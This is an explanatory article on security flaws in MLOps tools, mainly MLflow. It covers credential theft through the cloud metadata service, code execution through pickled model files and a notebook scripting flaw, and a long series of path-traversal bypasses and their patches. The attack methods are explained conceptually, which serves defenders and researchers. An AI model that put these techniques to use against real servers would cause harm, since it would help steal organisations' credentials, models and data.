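# Security flaws in MLOps platforms, experiment trackers and model registries

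## What experiment trackers, model registries and pipeline services do

MLOps (machine learning operations) is the work of turning a trained model into something an organisation can run every day. An MLOps platform is software that manages how models are trained, recorded, stored and deployed. Some platforms are mainly experiment trackers, which record the settings, measurements and output files of training runs. Others centre on a model registry, a catalogue of trained model versions from which applications fetch the one to run. Pipeline services automate the steps between raw data and a working model. In *Towards Secure MLOps*, Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of MLOps to 2015 and cite a market worth $2.2 billion in 2024.

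JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) describes how the company's researchers examined six popular open-source MLOps platforms and disclosed more than 20 vulnerabilities. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026) reports that attackers were using a flaw in MLflow, the best-known of these tools, to steal cloud credentials.

Understanding most of these flaws requires knowing which part of a platform holds which credentials, and which part accepts data from another without checking it. MLflow is a good example. It is an open-source platform that combines an experiment tracker with a model registry, and it has more than 60 million downloads a month. Suppose a data scientist at a bank is training a model to flag fraudulent card payments, and the bank runs its own MLflow server.

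### From the training script to the database

MLflow's *Architecture Overview* divides the system into four parts. Data scientists import the client library into their own scripts. The tracking server is the web server through which users and programs read and write the tracker's records. It is backed by a database, which MLflow calls the backend store, and an artifact store, which is disk or cloud storage for artifacts (the models, datasets, plots and other files that a training run uses or produces). Someone working alone doesn't need the server, because the client library can write directly to a local database and folder. A team needs it to collect everyone's runs in one place.

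The bank's training script first specifies the server's address. Each time the script logs a parameter, such as a learning rate, or a measurement, such as the share of fraudulent payments the model caught, the client library sends a web request to the server. If the bank requires a login, the training machine must hold a username and password or an access token, which the library reads from environment variables (named settings that a program picks up when it starts). The machine also needs credentials to read the payment data.

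The server cannot check the measurements. If a script reports 99% accuracy, the server records 99% accuracy, and anyone who later compares runs relies on that record.

Parameters and measurements go into the database. According to MLflow's self-hosting guide, new installations have defaulted to SQLite since version 3.7.0. SQLite stores the database in one file on the server's disk. For production use with many simultaneous requests, the MLflow documentation suggests PostgreSQL or MySQL, which run as separate services. The documented way to connect one is to start the tracking server with an address that contains the database username and password. The tracking server is then the database's only user, so the database cannot distinguish requests made for the fraud team from those made for marketing. The tracking server, or something in front of it, must enforce any rule about who may see which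 experiment.

### Proxied and direct access to artifacts

Trained models are too large for the database, so they go to the artifact store. Companies often use cloud storage for this, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, which is a named container for files. The database keeps only the location of each run's files. The operator chooses how files get into the bucket when starting the server, and this choice determines who holds the bucket's credentials.

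Under proxied access, which is the default, the client sends the file to the tracking server, and the server writes it to the bucket with its own cloud permissions. The run's record stores an address beginning `mlflow-artifacts:/`, which the server translates into the real location. Data scientists therefore need no storage credentials, but because every request uses the server's, the bucket, like the database, cannot distinguish between users. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* warns that all users with access to the server in this mode also have access to the artifacts it serves.

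Under direct access, the operator turns the proxy off and gives the server the bucket's address to pass on. The client gets the address for a run's files from the server, then uploads them to the bucket with its own credentials, so large models don't have to pass through the tracking server. MLflow's documentation says this "might not be a good practice for access and security governance". The risk depends largely on how narrowly the organisation limits each person's storage permissions. The UK Ministry of Justice's *MLFlow Tracking Server* guidance describes a fairly careful version, in which new users get a password for the server and, separately, permission to read and write the S3 path that holds their own model files. Someone who stole one analyst's storage credentials would get access only to that path. If the ministry had instead copied one key for the whole bucket onto every laptop,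 direct access would be clearly worse than a proxy.

Even with direct access, the server may hold storage credentials. Since version 3.15.0, when a user downloads a file from S3 through MLflow's web pages, the server can create a presigned URL, a link that lets anyone who has it fetch the file straight from storage. The server needs storage credentials to create the link, which lasts five minutes by default. Operators of proxied servers can also require presigned links for run and model files. The server then still holds credentials and handles requests to list or delete files, but the contents of those files no longer pass through it.

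MLflow permanently sets the storage location when someone creates an experiment, so experiments created before a switch to proxied access continue to use direct access. If the bank adopted the proxy to get storage keys off its laptops, it would have to start new experiments before it could withdraw the keys.

In either mode, MLflow identifies the bucket by name. S3 bucket names are unique worldwide, but once the bank deletes a bucket, a stranger can create another with the same name. MLflow would then send the bank's models to the stranger's bucket. An optional setting prevents this by telling S3 to refuse the transfer unless the expected account owns the bucket.

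### Service accounts and the metadata service

On a cloud machine, the server can get its storage credentials from a service account, an identity for software with its own permissions, instead of from a password typed into a file. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an administrator can attach a service account to a virtual machine, and applications on that machine can then reach whatever the account can reach. The equivalent in Amazon Web Services (AWS) is called a role. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* uses access to an S3 bucket as its example, and acknowledges that customers sometimes grant a role more permissions than the application requires. A machine can have only one role at a time, so if the bank ran a second program on the same machine as MLflow, both would have the same permissions.

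An application gets these temporary credentials from the metadata service, which the cloud machine reaches at an internal address. On AWS, the service returns an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS replaces the credentials automatically, and its programming libraries fetch them without any instruction from the developer. An MLflow server can therefore open its bucket with no key in its configuration.

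Only software on the machine can reach the address, but an outsider may be able to make a web server running there send a request to it. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and AWS warns customers about services that make web requests on their behalf. AWS later introduced a second version of the metadata service in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. Unlike the older version, it requires a program to obtain a secret token with an unusual type of request and include that token in every later request. According to AWS's analysis, this protects against the vast majority of SSRF flaws.

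### From the registry to production

If the tenth training run produces the best fraud model, the data scientist registers it by asking the server to create a new version under a name such as `fraud-model`. The request specifies where the model's files are and which run produced them. The version number goes up by one with each new version.

The server does little to check that location. An operator can require it to match a pattern, for example to allow only the bank's production bucket, but MLflow sets no pattern by default. Users can also tag a version as having passed its pre-deployment checks, but the tag is just text and is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it.

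A version can go live through an alias, a movable name that points to one version of a model. MLflow's registry documentation uses `champion` as an example. The bank's payment application loads whichever version of `fraud-model` has the `champion` alias at the time. Moving the alias to another version replaces the model in production without any change to the application, so anyone with permission to move the alias can change which version runs in production.

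The application needs a login for the tracking server if the bank requires one, and under direct access it also needs storage credentials. It has to rely on the registry for the choice of model, which is dangerous because loading a model in many common formats can run code hidden in the file. That code would run in the application if the application loads the model itself, which JFrog calls embedding. It would run on a separate server if that server loads the model and answers queries about individual payments, which JFrog calls serving. Seldon Core, an open-source serving tool, packages the model and the software it needs in a container and runs it on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

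### Pipelines, hosted trackers and managed platforms

A pipeline service automates these steps, running them on a schedule or whenever the data changes. When new payment records arrive, the pipeline trains a new model, evaluates it and, if the results are good enough, deploys it. Kubeflow is a popular open-source platform whose users define such pipelines in Python.

Pipeline services are designed to run code that users submit, so anyone who can create a pipeline can run programs of their choosing on the platform's machines, possibly with the permissions of those machines' service account. JFrog found that only some platforms confine these programs to containers.

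Like MLflow, ClearML and Weights & Biases track experiments and have a registry, according to a comparison on a teaching site, Lilly Tech Systems' *Introduction to MLflow*. ClearML is open source and free to self-host, like MLflow, and can also serve models. Weights & Biases is primarily a commercial service hosted by its maker, and only enterprise customers can host it themselves, so most users keep their records on another company's servers.

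The large cloud companies sell the same functions as managed services. AWS's *MLflow Tracking Servers* covers MLflow servers that customers create inside SageMaker AI, Amazon's machine learning service. Databricks, a data-platform company, puts registered models in a catalogue with its own access controls, and its *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* mentions read-only access to production models as one use for these controls. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI are broader platforms that handle the process from training data to deployed model. With a managed service, the bank doesn't have to run the server, but the service still needs an identity with permission to read the training data and store the finished model, and somebody has to decide what else that identity may do.

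### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

A CVE is the public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability, though people often use the term for the flaw itself. CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record per vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Partner organisations around the world contribute to it. The MLflow flaw that attackers exploited in August 2026 is CVE-2026-64849. Its official record, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw that needs no login and was fixed in version 3.15.0. By early November, PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, offered version 3.18.0.

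A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. On the current scales, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical, so the MLflow flaw, at 9.3, was critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's own scores cover only the innate features of a flaw, not whether anyone is exploiting it or how much harm it could do to a particular organisation. The MLflow flaw rates 9.3 both on the bank's server and on a student's test server with an empty bucket. If a vendor discloses a flaw without publishing any details, the database assumes the worst and assigns a 10.

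### Why attackers want these servers

Of those two servers, the bank's is much more useful to an intruder because it connects storage, computing and production. It can open the bucket that holds the bank's models and any datasets that training runs saved there. Deleting a run leaves its files in place until someone uses a separate clean-up command, so the bucket may also hold files the bank has forgotten. A pipeline service adds computing power and a legitimate way to run code on it. The registry affects production because the payment application will load whichever model the champion alias points to.

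Patel and colleagues cite research by IBM's X-Force security team that followed these connections on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Vertex AI. An attacker needed only valid credentials to steal models and training data, poison the data, and exploit production pipelines and the large data stores behind them. The attackers who exploited MLflow in August 2026 did not need a login. According to watchTowr, a security firm that Arghire quotes, they started within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number, targeting cloud servers and using them to take credentials from the metadata service.

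## Flaws by design and flaws of implementation

After studying six platforms, JFrog distinguished implementation flaws from inherent flaws. An implementation flaw is a programming or configuration mistake, such as a missing check, and should get a CVE and a patch. One example is the request-forgery flaw in MLflow that attackers exploited in August 2026, which MLflow's developers could fix by releasing a new version. An inherent flaw follows from a format or feature working as designed. For example, many model formats run code as part of their normal operation, so MLflow's developers cannot remove the danger of loading a model file by releasing a new version.

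JFrog illustrates inherent flaws with an imaginary Python package whose function `unjson_and_unpickle` extracts a pickle from a message and loads it. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading a pickle from a stranger can run code the stranger put in it. Even so, JFrog thinks most people would agree that the function doesn't deserve a CVE. Python's manual warns about untrusted pickles, the function's name makes its purpose plain, and in most cases nobody could make it safe without breaking it. JFrog is more worried about machine learning, a newer field where users may not know which actions are dangerous. A security update may not protect them from an inherent flaw.

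### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most of the instructions create simple values such as numbers, text and lists, but some call a Python function with particular arguments, because some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone. The object's own code can choose that function when the object is saved. An attacker can therefore build an object that names a function for running operating-system commands and supplies the command. Saving the object writes both into the file, and Python runs the command when somebody loads it.

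The call happens during loading, so inspecting the result afterwards is too late to prevent it. The rest of the file can be an ordinary model. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, demonstrated this in its *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) by attaching the harmful object to models such as a small neural network. If someone did this to the bank's fraud model, the payment application might run the attacker's command and then go on scoring payments as usual.

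Many MLflow models use cloudpickle, an extension of pickle that carries the same danger and can also save functions and classes defined in a data scientist's own script.

### Other model and dataset formats

According to JFrog, most model formats in use can run code when a model is loaded, including some that don't use pickle. Its researchers put compiled Python code in a model saved in the H5 format of Keras, a neural-network library, and loading the model opened the calculator program. JFrog recommends that organisations use only formats that don't allow code to run on loading, such as Safetensors, which stores a model's numerical weights.

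Datasets are usually safer. JFrog found one exception, in Hugging Face Datasets, a library for downloading datasets from the public Hugging Face site. If a dataset's repository contained a Python script with the same name as the repository, the library ran the script by default. A data scientist downloading a table of exam questions could unknowingly run a program as well. Version 2.20.0, released in mid-2024, runs such scripts only if the user explicitly allows it.

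The change shows that JFrog slightly overstated its claim that inherent flaws have no patches. Hugging Face couldn't make a stranger's script safe, but it could stop running it without the user's permission. People who relied on the old behaviour had to add a setting to their code.

### CVE-2024-27132 and the Jupyter notebook

An MLflow recipe is a YAML file of settings for building a model. YAML is a data format and shouldn't run anything. In February 2024, JFrog's *MLflow untrusted recipe XSS* (2024) disclosed that running a stranger's recipe could run the stranger's code. The flaw, CVE-2024-27132, affected MLflow up to version 2.9.2.

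It starts with an implementation mistake in MLflow, which inserted values from the recipe into a web page template without filtering them. If a value contained a JavaScript script, the browser ran it as part of the page. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a common flaw in web software. On its own, a script in a browser can do fairly little to the computer.

Data scientists often run MLflow in JupyterLab, a web application where they write Python in blocks called cells and see each cell's output below it. Jupyter displays web content in that output without isolating it from the rest of the page. The page can also run any Python code, since running code is the purpose of a notebook. JFrog wrote a script that adds a new cell, fills it with Python and runs it. The Python runs on the machine that hosts Jupyter, which may be a laptop or a shared server with access to the training data.

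The victim has to run the malicious recipe, but it need not come from a suspicious source. JFrog points out that an attacker on the local network could alter a trusted recipe if it travelled over an insecure connection. JFrog's *MLflow untrusted dataset XSS* (2024) describes a related flaw, CVE-2024-27133, in which MLflow also failed to filter the fields of dataset tables, so even a trustworthy recipe was dangerous if it used a malicious dataset.

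MLflow could repair its own filters, but a similar mistake in another library would have the same effect in Jupyter. JFrog therefore advises treating every XSS flaw in a machine learning library as possible code execution. It also released XSSGuard, a JupyterLab extension that isolates risky types of output.

### HiddenLayer's ten CVEs for MLflow

HiddenLayer's June 2024 report covers ten CVEs. Eight concern loading a model, one concerns a pickle inside a recipe, and one concerns MLflow projects, which are packages of code that other people can run.

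| CVE | What the victim loads or runs | MLflow versions affected since |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37052, CVE-2024-37053 | scikit-learn model | 1.1.0 |
| CVE-2024-37054 | PyFunc model (MLflow's general wrapper for Python models) | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-37055 | pmdarima forecasting model | 1.24.0 |
| CVE-2024-37056 | LightGBM model of the scikit-learn type | 1.23.0 |
| CVE-2024-37057 | TensorFlow model with custom objects | 2.0.0rc0 |
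| CVE-2024-37058 | LangChain agent | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37059 | PyTorch model | 0.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37060 | Recipe with a pickle file | 1.27.0 |
| CVE-2024-37061 | MLflow project | 1.11.0 |

In each of the model attacks, the attacker logs a model containing a malicious pickle to the tracking server, and the pickle's code runs on the machine of whoever loads the model. HiddenLayer scored every entry 8.8, assuming the attacker needs no account. That assumption is right for a server without a login, but on the bank's server the attacker would first need permission to upload models.

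HiddenLayer reported the problems to MLflow on 20 December 2023. The maintainers acknowledged receipt on 27 February 2024, after four follow-up messages. HiddenLayer's timeline shows no substantive reply before the company published on 4 June. HiddenLayer can issue CVE numbers itself, so it didn't need the maintainers' agreement to obtain them. GCVE's *CVE-2024-37052* (2024), a public copy of the record, lists HiddenLayer as the issuer. HiddenLayer, which sells protection against such problems, therefore both found the problem and decided that it counted as a vulnerability.

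### Whether documented dangers should get CVEs

The case for issuing these CVEs is mainly practical. A warning in a manual helps only those who read it, while a CVE can appear in the scanners that companies run on their software. A CVE may also put pressure on vendors. MLflow later added a setting to block pickles, and *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*, by the security firm SecureLayer7, attributes the change to the earlier advisories.

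Ray, a platform for running computing jobs across many machines, accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could reach it. Its maintainers disputed the resulting CVE because their documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks. JFrog calls this an unreasonable requirement that few users can enforce, and cites research by the security firm Oligo, which found that attackers had exploited thousands of Ray servers. The documented restriction had not prevented users from running these servers on networks that attackers could reach.

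The argument against giving design flaws CVEs is that a CVE normally leads to a patch, and nobody can patch these flaws without removing the feature. A company's scanner then reports a problem that its staff can't clear by updating. For the LangChain flaw, Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024) lists no fixed version. The software supplier Chainguard marked the scikit-learn flaw as fixed in 2.13.2, but later changed the status to "pending upstream fix" because the latest versions were still affected (*CGA-3f38-vqc4-r77r*).

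A database can also make the opposite error and list too few versions as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1643* (2026), published in July 2026, gives 2.14.1 as the last version with the scikit-learn flaw, yet much newer versions still load pickled models by default. A scanner that relied on this record would wrongly report the flaw as fixed once the bank upgraded to 2.15.

Two of HiddenLayer's ten entries are hard to defend as vulnerabilities. In CVE-2024-37060, the attacker gives the victim a project containing a harmful pickle and a Python script that loads it. By the time the pickle loads, the victim is already running the attacker's script, which could do the same damage without the pickle. CVE-2024-37061 concerns the command that a project file specifies as its starting point, and running that command is what a project file is for. The other eight entries, which involve loading models, are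 more persuasive because people who fetch a model from their employer's registry may reasonably think they are fetching data rather than code.

*Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) cites a definition of a vulnerability as something that permits "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Under that definition, a vendor can narrow what counts as a vulnerability by publishing its policy. XGBoost, a popular library of decision-tree models, says in its *Security disclosure* that it is impractical to check everything in a supplied model file, and expects users to rely on their operating system's protections. BentoML, an open-source tool for serving models, does not accept reports about pickle in some of its internal services.

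BentoML did fix CVE-2025-27520, though, which also came from unsafe loading of saved objects. GitLab's *CVE-2025-27520* (2025) explains that the flaw let any user run code on the server without logging in. Nobody had to choose to load a suspicious model. The most important factors seem to be who can supply the file and whether the person or program loading it has agreed to trust them. This is difficult to judge with a shared model registry. The bank's payment application trusts the registry, but the bank may never have meant it to trust everyone who can upload files there.

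MLflow's maintainers have also patched flaws that can be exploited only with a malicious model. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* describes one in version 3.8.0, in which MLflow copied a model's list of required packages into an operating-system command without checking it. The maintainers then listed a fix for command injection through malicious models in version 3.8.1. An attacker who could upload such a model could probably have used a pickle to run code anyway, but this was still an implementation flaw, because a list of packages isn't supposed to contain commands.

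Researchers continue to issue CVEs for unsafe model loading. HiddenLayer later added CVE-2026-3071, from February 2026, to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2024). It covers a function in the Flair library that loads language models.

### How far MLflow has restricted pickle

MLflow now offers ways to avoid pickle, but it still loads pickled models unless the operator forbids it. The release notes reproduced in *pypi mlflow 3.11.1* announce safer formats for scikit-learn and PyTorch models. The scikit-learn format, skops, requires users to list any custom types they trust. According to MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, such formats will become the default in a future release, although the same page also says skops is already the default for scikit-learn. Users of the safer PyTorch format must provide an example input and can't move a loaded model from one GPU to another.

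MLflow 3.18.0, which Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* dates to 4 November 2026, added a stricter setting that lets an operator block any model that runs its own code. The older setting blocked only pickle and cloudpickle, but a model can run code in other ways, such as through an included folder of Python files. The strict setting also blocks models saved with Models From Code, the alternative to pickle that MLflow recommends for LangChain and custom Python models, because it stores a Python script and runs it on loading. MLflow's general loading function and its command for serving models are disabled too, so the bank might have to rewrite its payment application before turning the setting on. MLflow leaves it off by default for compatibility with existing models.

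Once MLflow let operators block pickles, a failure to block them became an implementation flaw. SecureLayer7 describes one such flaw in the code for models from statsmodels, a statistics library. That code never checked the older setting, so an operator who had turned pickle off could still load a harmful pickle. MLflow 3.15.0 added the check. Version 3.18.0 corrected the PyTorch code, which had imported a module named by the model file before checking whether pickle was allowed.

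PyTorch's developers made loading safer by default in version 2.6. However, a bug-bounty submission posted on Hugging Face, *MLflow F006 PyTorch weights_only=False Cloudpickle RCE*, reports that MLflow 3.12.0 overrode that default and still loaded complete Python objects.

On Databricks, MLflow skips most of these checks whatever the operator chooses, on the grounds that Databricks' managed artifact store prevents unauthorised changes to models. That protects the stored file, but an application may load a temporary copy. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4137*, MLflow versions before 3.11.0 put downloaded models in folders that other users of the same machine could alter. An attacker could replace a pickled model there and wait for someone to load it. The entry describes this as especially serious on shared network drives, and gives Databricks as an example.

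## How MLflow's file-path checks failed

Path traversal is a flaw that lets a request reach files outside the only folder it should have access to. An attacker can exploit it without anyone loading a file, whereas a malicious model file is harmless until somebody loads it.

Suppose the bank's tracking server keeps its artifacts in `/mlflow/artifacts`. A request for `fraud/model.pkl` should return the file at that path inside the folder. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a path that begins with enough repetitions of `../` leads to the top of the disk, and from there into any other folder.

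In early versions of MLflow, three of the server's functions passed the path from a request to the code that handles artifacts without checking it, according to *CVE-2023-30172*, an analysis by the security company Miggo. Version 2.0 added a check to all three. A bug report on Vulners, a vulnerability database, quotes the checking function as it stood in 2023. The function rejected any path that had two dots as a folder name or started with a slash. On Windows, it also rejected paths with backslashes.

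### CVE-2023-1177 and the model version's source

In early 2023, researchers at Protect AI, a company that sells security for machine learning, found that they could choose the folder themselves, so they didn't have to escape from it. According to Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), they installed MLflow, ran one of its example experiments and used a proxy to read every request between the browser and the server. When they registered a model, the request contained a field that the web page hadn't shown them, `source`, which gives the location of the model's files. The server accepted whatever they put in it.

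The researchers first registered a model version whose source was the private SSH key of the user who had started the server, which would let them log in to the machine. Nothing useful seemed to happen, but the proxy's log showed an error from an endpoint that MLflow's documentation didn't mention. This endpoint takes a model name, a version number and a file name, then looks for the file in that version's source folder. It returned an error because the researchers had entered a file as the source instead of a folder. They registered another version with the key's folder as its source, asked the endpoint for the key by name, and received it.

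MLflow's existing check missed the attack because it looked for paths that led outside a folder. The researchers requested a plain file name, which had no dots or slashes to reject, and MLflow did not check the source folder itself.

An attacker needed no login and could read any file that the server's account could read. Constantin, in *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, adds that an attacker could set the source to the address of the server's S3 bucket, and the server would then fetch the company's models for them. He gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023) gives it 9.8.

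The flaw affected every version before 2.2.1, but only on servers started with `mlflow server` or `mlflow ui`. Databricks' managed MLflow and MLflow on Azure Machine Learning don't use those commands, so their customers were unaffected, as were people who used the client library without a server. Anyone who could reach the bank's server over the network could have exploited the flaw.

MLflow's maintainers fixed the problem within weeks, but Constantin found no mention of a security fix in the release notes for 2.2.1. Administrators who read the notes in the three weeks before the disclosure therefore had no particular reason to upgrade quickly.

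A related flaw, CVE-2023-1176, revealed much less. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-1176* (2023), it let a user check whether a particular file existed on the server, and its severity score was only 3.3. GitLab lists 2.2.1 as the fixed version, while Protect AI's announcement of both flaws, *AIØD*, lists 2.2.2. The later version is probably right, because MLflow's release notes for 2.2.2 include a change that stops people from using a file path as the name of a registered model.

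### Repairs and bypasses in 2023

The maintainers couldn't reject every source on the server's disk, because some users keep their models there. Version 2.2.2 allowed a local source if the request also named a training run and the source was inside that run's artifact folder. For all other sources, the server had to distinguish local addresses from remote ones.

MLflow writes these addresses as URIs, the general format that includes web addresses. In `s3://bank-models/fraud`, the scheme is `s3`, the host is `bank-models` and the path is `/fraud`. A URI with the scheme `file` normally refers to a file on the same machine and leaves the host empty.

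Protect AI's second post titled *Hacking AI* (2023) dates the first bypass, CVE-2023-2780, to 27 March 2023, four days after the company published the original flaw. The attacker used a `file` address with a single dot in place of the host. The server's check treated any address with a host as remote, so it accepted this one. The file-handling code then ignored the dot and read the rest as an absolute path on the server's disk.

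In *Disallow using a file URI as model version source*, MLflow maintainer harupy changed the test so that a dot or `localhost` also counted as local. A reviewer asked for `127.0.0.1`, which refers to the same machine, and harupy added it. The change also rejected `file` addresses as sources unless the operator turned on a setting. Snyk's *Arbitrary File Read Affecting mlflow package* (2023) lists 2.3.0 as the fixed version.

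By then the maintainers had received another private report on 20 April. This time the attacker used an address that really was remote and added pairs of dots at the end. The server checked the type of address but not whether its path led outside the artifact store. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-2356*, the US standards agency's formal description of what appears to be the same flaw, attributes it to missing code in the function that validates sources.

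Protect AI concluded from the patch that this bypass exposed only the remote store, but it may have underestimated the problem. A bug report on Vulners describes a source with a relative path that returned files from the tracking server's own disk. This worked with several schemes, including `http` and `https`.

The maintainers' advisory, listed in OSV as *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* (2023), says they fixed a flaw "very similar" to the original in version 2.3.1, released on 27 April. Protect AI instead told readers that version 2.2.3 stopped both bypasses, but OSV's list of MLflow releases goes straight from 2.2.2 to 2.3.0.

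The check on file names could miss full Windows paths that start with a drive letter, such as `C:/`. Such a path contains no pair of dots, doesn't start with a slash and needn't contain a backslash, so the check accepted it as an ordinary name inside the artifacts folder. Windows then opened it as a full path. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-3765* reports seven affected endpoints, which MLflow repaired in version 2.5.0.

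Version 2.9.2 fixed at least five more traversal flaws, most of which became public in December 2023. One involved URL encoding, which represents a character as a percent sign and a two-character code, so a dot becomes `%2e`. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-6831*, the function checked the path before decoding it, so encoded dots passed the check. The fix made the function decode the path first.

Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2023) covers another of the five, CVE-2023-6909, which also let an attacker read files through a registered model version. A third, CVE-2023-6977, had the same effect, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-6977* (2023) gives it a score of 10. It may be the flaw described in Snyk's *Arbitrary File Read Affecting mlflow package* (2023), which Snyk published at almost the same time, although Snyk lists 2.10.0 as the fixed version rather than 2.9.2. The flaw in *Arbitrary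 File Read* again let an attacker get past the check for local addresses that harupy had corrected in the spring.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-3573* (2024) reports that the test for local addresses failed again, this time by classing some addresses with no scheme or the `file` scheme as remote.

### URL fragments and parameters in 2024

A web address can continue after its path. Parameters follow a semicolon, a query string follows a question mark and a fragment follows a hash sign. A fragment usually marks a place on a web page, and browsers don't send it to the server. MLflow accepted all of these parts in storage addresses, where they have little use.

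An earlier patch blocked attacks that hid pairs of dots in a URI's query string, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-2928* (2024), it did not cover the fragment. The old attack therefore still worked with a hash sign in place of the question mark, as Tenable's *CVE-2024-1483* describes. NVD's *CVE-2024-1594 Detail* reports an attack that used a fragment in an experiment's artifact location and compares it with CVE-2023-6909. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3848* (2024) describes another fragment attack that directly bypassed the fix for CVE-2023-6909. GitLab also lists a variant that used a semicolon.

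Two more flaws came from decoding, a problem the 2023 repairs had tried to fix. CVE-2024-1558 let attackers read files (NVD, *CVE-2024-1558 Detail*), and CVE-2024-1560 let them delete whole directories (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-1641*).

| Flaw | What the check examined | What the file-handling code used | MLflow versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-1594 | The experiment's location without its fragment | A path in the fragment | Before 2.11.3 |
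| CVE-2024-2928 | The query string, but not the fragment | Pairs of dots in the fragment | Before 2.11.3 |
| CVE-2024-3848 | The address without its fragment | A path in the fragment, whatever the scheme | Up to 2.11.1 |
| CVE-2024-1558 | A decoded form of the model's source | The original source | Up to at least 2.9.2 |
| CVE-2024-1560 | The path after one round of decoding | The path after a second round | Up to 2.9.2 |

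The upper limits for CVE-2024-1594 and CVE-2024-3848 come from *CVE-2024-1594* (2024) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and Checkmarx's *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory*. Miggo's *CVE-2024-1558* lists MLflow 2.12.1 as the first version patched against that flaw.

CVE-2024-2928 is the most instructive of these because the attack combines several requests that each look acceptable. Snyk's *Improper Access Control Affecting mlflow package* (2024) describes the steps. The attacker creates an experiment whose artifact location looks like a web address but has a path to a system folder in its fragment. The server accepts and stores this location. The attacker then starts a run in the experiment, which inherits that location. Finally, the attacker registers a model version that names this run and gives the system folder as its source.

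The server accepts the last request, probably because of an exception MLflow made in version 2.2.2, which allows a local source inside the run's artifact folder. The server locates that folder from the stored location, reads the path in the fragment, and finds that the source matches. The attacker can then download files from the system folder through the endpoint that Protect AI had found a year earlier.

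The problem came back in 2025 with a flaw that GitLab lists in MLflow 2.15.1, affecting servers that used DBFS, the Databricks file system. The server checked the path in a DBFS address but not the query string or parameters, then put the whole address into a local file location.

### How writing a file leads to running code

An attacker who can write files to a server as well as read them can often take control of it by overwriting scripts, program code or settings that other programs use. For example, many Linux servers have a file that lists the SSH keys allowed to log in to an account, and an attacker who overwrites it with their own key can then log in. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2023) uses this example to explain why a flaw that allows file writes can easily lead to code execution.

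That Snyk entry concerns CVE-2023-6976, one of the flaws fixed in version 2.9.2, which let an attacker write files anywhere the server's account could write. Snyk attributes the bypass to a hash sign in the file name. Miggo's *CVE-2023-6976* gives a more general explanation, based on the patch. MLflow's checking function returned a safe version of the path, but the code that called it still used the user's original text. The patch made that code use the returned path.

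The same release fixed CVE-2023-6975, which also led to code execution. GitLab's *CVE-2023-6975* (2023) classifies it as path traversal and says an attacker could run commands on the machine, but doesn't explain how. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-6975 mlflow* (2023) gives it a severity score of 9.8.

In 2026 this happened again with CVE-2026-2033. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from a vulnerability programme run by the security company Trend, describes a missing check on artifact paths. An attacker could run code without logging in, presumably by writing a file to the right place, and the code would have the permissions of the account that runs the tracking server. A researcher reported the flaw on 31 July 2025, and the programme published it on 13 February 2026. GitLab's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact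 Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* links the repair to a test release of version 3.8.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.1.

An attacker can also put the path inside an archive, such as a `tar.gz` file, that somebody else will unpack. The archive stores a name for each file, and the program that unpacks it appends each name to the destination folder's path. A name that begins with `../` can therefore put a file outside that folder. GitLab lists two 2026 advisories for MLflow's Python model code, which unpacked archives without checking these names. One of the advisories covers versions before 3.7.0.

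This flaw endangers the machine that unpacks the archive, which isn't necessarily the tracking server. If the bank trained models for several teams on a shared cluster, a malicious archive from one team could overwrite files belonging to another. Unpacking the archive would be enough to overwrite them, even if it contained no pickle and the victim never loaded the model.

MLflow had a similar flaw in how it downloaded datasets from the web. According to GitLab's 2024 description, MLflow took the file's name from the server's response or the URL and used it without sanitizing it. Whoever controlled the server could therefore choose where the file was saved on a data scientist's computer. GitLab lists the affected version as MLflow 8.2.1, which doesn't exist.

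### CVE-2026-2614 and prompt tags

MLflow's registry can now hold trained models and prompts, the written instructions that applications send to language models. MLflow stores a prompt as a kind of model version with the tag `mlflow.prompt.is_prompt`. When the server received a request with this tag, it skipped the check on the source.

That would make some sense for a real prompt, which is only text and has no folder of model files to protect. But the person sending the request chooses the tag, so an attacker could add it to any new version and give a folder on the server's disk as the source. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-2614*, the endpoint that returns a model version's files didn't check whether the version was a prompt, so it read from that folder. The attacker again needed no login.

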